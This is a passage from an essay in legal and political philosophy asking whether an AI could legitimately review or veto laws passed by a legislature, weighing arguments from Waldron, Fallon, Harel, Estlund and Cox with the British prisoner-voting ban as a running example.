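A tester can count how often the AI objects to laws that the legislature has passed, but frequent objections aren't evidence that its errors are independent of MPs' errors. An AI could object to many legitimate laws and still miss the same violations as MPs. Fallon's search for a distinctive perspective is a reasonable substitute for a measurement. For example, an AI might work through how a law would apply to thousands of different people before MPs voted on it. MPs would have some reason to think it didn't share all their blind spots if it regularly found effects that they agreed they had overlooked.

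#### Whether blocking a law is the safer mistake

The case for a second veto also assumes that failing to protect a right is worse than protecting it too much. Waldron objects that a court can violate rights by striking down a law meant to protect them, as in *Prigg*. He also thinks a bill of rights that lists property but not welfare may lead judges to give property too much weight and so strike down laws that help the poor. An AI could do the same if its developers gave it a similar list.

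Fallon accepts part of this. He discusses Ran Hirschl's study of new bills of rights in Israel, Canada, South Africa and New Zealand, which found that courts expanded privacy and free expression but did little for economic equality, and sometimes obstructed it. He also accepts that his argument fails when fundamental rights are on both sides. For example, a law against hate speech may protect a minority's equality while limiting a speaker's freedom. Protecting one right too much then means protecting the other too little, so neither mistake is safer. Fallon tentatively suggests that courts should first ask whether a case could reasonably involve such a conflict. If so, they should leave it to the legislature or let the legislature override their decision.

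That answer is sensible, but somebody has to decide which cases involve a conflict of rights. Abortion does if a fetus has rights, which is a large part of what people disagree about. Prisoner voting fits Fallon's argument better, because the British government didn't defend the ban mainly as a way to protect anyone else's rights. Parliament would probably do less harm by wrongly giving prisoners the vote than by wrongly taking it from tens of thousands of people.

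Waldron has argued elsewhere that majorities have a right to govern themselves. On that view, every wrongful veto violates a right, and there may be no reason to prefer wrongful vetoes to bad laws. Fallon thinks some individual rights matter more than majority rule, a view he calls reasonable and widely held but doesn't try to prove.

### A fair hearing

Another defense of a judge that doesn't rely on accuracy is that people have a right to a hearing. The legal philosopher Alon Harel argues that anyone who believes a law violates their rights is entitled to voice the complaint, receive a justification, and have someone reconsider the decision, even if hearings don't lead to better decisions. An AI could offer a hearing to every prisoner in Britain at once, which no court could do.

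Estlund (2015), in *Comments on Alon Harel, Why Law Matters*, doubts that anyone can separate hearings from accuracy so completely. He compares Harel's argument to a case for medical care that never mentions health. If the quality of the decision didn't matter, a court could listen politely, read out a prewritten justification, and toss a coin. People would object because they want the judge to understand their arguments and change the decision if those arguments are good. An AI that answered every point in a prisoner's complaint would give him a real hearing only if good arguments could change its verdict.

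Other writers also defend courts without saying that judges know best. Lever's *Democracy and Judicial Review* argues that judges can embody democratic forms of representation, accountability and participation, and that democratic arguments for review don't depend on judges protecting rights better than legislators do. Hickey's *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review* questions the sceptics' claim that their opponents put justice ahead of legitimacy. Arguments like Lever's are hard to extend to an AI, which belongs to no community of citizens and answers only to the people who control it.

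### Expertise that people may reject

Estlund doesn't think accuracy is enough to give anyone authority either. In his view, a procedure's tendency to reach good decisions helps justify it, but the claim that it has this tendency must be beyond reasonable objection. He imagines that the best possible judges are Catholics who graduated from a particular law school in California. Even if this were true, it might not be an acceptable reason for putting them in charge, because other citizens could reasonably reject it.

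Even if an AI were right about 85 of every 100 contested laws and Parliament about 60, a citizen who could reasonably doubt those figures would likewise have no duty to accept the AI's rulings. Estlund's requirement is stricter than a demand for accuracy, because a perfect judge would fail it if its credentials were disputed.

Harel complained that it insults ordinary citizens to say that judges protect rights better than they do. Estlund, who doesn't object to expertise as such, replies that it isn't obviously insulting to say that some people do a job better than others, although ranking citizens by race, gender or perhaps formal education might be. An AI has a small advantage, since putting it in charge wouldn't rank one group of citizens above another, but people might still resent the developers who chose its values.

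Estlund's main difficulty is saying whose objections count. If everyone's do, no institution could have authority, because someone will always reject it. If only reasonable objections count, somebody has to decide which ones are reasonable, and people will disagree about that too. In his comments on Harel, Estlund admits that he has no answer.

A prisoner could also use the requirement to argue for the AI. If the AI is more accurate, he will lose a right it would have protected, because other people doubted its credentials, and he might reasonably object to that too. Estlund's best response is probably that the prisoner has only asserted that the AI is more accurate, and that in politics an assertion isn't enough. This response is convincing as long as nobody has good evidence of the AI's accuracy, but it would be much harder to defend if the AI had passed every test both sides had agreed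 on beforehand.

### Not knowing what "better" means

People who object to machines making important decisions often claim a right to a human decision. Defenders of the machines reply that people are instead entitled to a better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Cox argues that these defenders wrongly assume that the people building the machine know what a better decision would be, and that if they don't know, they can just pick a standard and build it in.

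Cox writes about normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do. More facts may not remove it. Even if a self-driving car could predict exactly whom it would injure by turning and whom by going straight, its designers could still be unsure which it should do.

Picking one standard ignores how much harm would follow if it is wrong. An MP might think the ban on prisoners voting is 60% likely to be legitimate. She rates ending a legitimate ban as a minor mistake, with a harm of 1, and keeping an illegitimate one as a serious wrong, with a harm of 10. The expected harm of keeping the ban is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the expected harm of ending it is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. She could sensibly vote to end the ban even though she thinks it is probably legitimate, whereas an AI built with only the likelier view would keep it.

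This is also a problem for anyone who wants to score judges on accuracy. If the ban is in fact legitimate, the tester will mark the MP's vote as a mistake, although it was reasonable given what she knew. She was trying to avoid the worse error, as Fallon's jurors do. A judge who does this will sometimes score lower than one who always follows the more likely view.

Cox's argument also weakens a popular reason for trusting human judges, that they can explain their decisions. A judge who is unsure which moral view is right may weigh several, along with how much is at stake on each, and then write an opinion that presents only one line of reasoning. Cox argues that even an honest and rational judge will therefore often give an explanation that doesn't match how she reached her decision. If so, the same mismatch in an AI isn't a reason to prefer a human judge.

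The strongest reply to Cox is that developers don't have to build in a single standard. Cox notes that engineers are working on systems that remain uncertain about their objectives and can say "I don't know". Cox also thinks machines may be able to help people make moral judgments. But an AI that weighs several moral views needs a weight for each. In the example, the verdict depends on the figures of 40% and 10, and supporters of the ban would choose different ones.

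MPs also pass general rules without being sure what justice requires. But when they vote on prisoner voting, they settle one question and can settle the next one differently, whereas choosing an AI to review every law may settle hundreds of questions at once, including some nobody has thought of yet. Cox calls this the problem of the scope of choice. A broad rule is probably right for self-driving cars, because there is no time to debate before a crash, but courts may exist partly so that people can argue about hard cases one at a time.

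### A veto or a warning

Most of these difficulties are less serious if the AI can only warn the legislature. Waldron has some sympathy for this kind of power. Legislators may not notice that a bill on marriage formalities or working hours affects someone's rights, so it is useful to have someone point this out. In New Zealand, the Attorney-General must tell Parliament about any part of a bill that appears to conflict with the country's bill of rights. In the United Kingdom, when judges declare a law incompatible with a protected right, a minister may use a fast-track procedure to change it. Elected politicians make the final decision in both countries.

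*The Core Case for Weak-Form Judicial Review* (Dixon 2017) defends non-final review on the grounds that it can correct legislative "blind spots" and "burdens of inertia". The British ban, which had apparently survived since 1870 without a substantive debate, may have been an example of both.

We can compare the options using the figures from the two-veto example, in which 100 of 1,000 bills violate a right. With the same error rates, the AI objects to 95 of the bills that the legislature passes and is right about only 14. Suppose that when the AI can only issue warnings, MPs drop half of the 14 bad bills and 5% of the 81 good ones. The table also includes a more cautious AI that blocks a law only when it finds a clear mistake, and so catches 40% of the violations that reach it and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate laws.

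| Arrangement | Rights-violating laws that take effect | Legitimate laws lost |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature alone | 20 | 90 |
| AI can veto any law | 6 | 171 |
| AI can veto only clear mistakes | 12 | 106 |
| AI can only warn | 13 | 94 |

With these invented figures, parliament loses nearly six legitimate laws for each violation prevented under a full veto, about two under a veto limited to clear mistakes, and less than one under a warning. The warning does well because MPs read the AI's argument and can reject it. They therefore need much less evidence that the AI is usually right, and mainly need to know that its warnings are sometimes useful and don't waste too much time. A parliament could test this in a year-long trial by asking MPs from every party which warnings had raised a point worth debating.

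Giving an AI a binding veto would require much stronger evidence. Supporters would have to show that the AI blocks few legitimate laws, that it catches violations the legislature would miss, and that preventing those violations is worth the loss of some legitimate laws. If Estlund is right, they would also have to show this in a way that no reasonable citizen could reject. No test of an AI on contested rights questions has come close to providing such evidence.

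Some arrangements fall between the two. A legislature could let the AI send a law back but keep the power to pass it again by an ordinary or slightly larger majority. Fallon thinks rulings on fundamental rights should have some protection against being overridden, but that mild protection is enough in a healthy democracy. He also sees "no plausible objection of political legitimacy" to a system of review that a majority adopts and a later majority can abolish.

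Waldron is less sure that a power to override solves the problem, because a ruling on rights can carry so much prestige that legislators hesitate to reject it. Canada's constitution lets legislatures pass some laws "notwithstanding" certain rights, but they rarely do so, partly because it makes them look indifferent to rights. The power doesn't cover the right to vote, so Parliament could not have used it after *Sauvé*. If voters believed that an AI was right 85% of the time, few MPs would want to explain why they had ignored it. The AI's warnings could then work like vetoes, even though no one had produced the evidence needed to justify giving it a veto.

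A warning also helps only if legislators are willing to act on it. The judges' warning in *Hirst* led MPs to debate the ban on prisoners voting, but they voted to keep it. The warning worked if the problem was that Parliament had never considered the question, but if the problem was that prisoners are unpopular and have no votes, another warning from an AI would probably have changed nothing. An argument for a binding veto would have to show that MPs voted out of bias rather than sincere conviction, and the vote is compatible with either.
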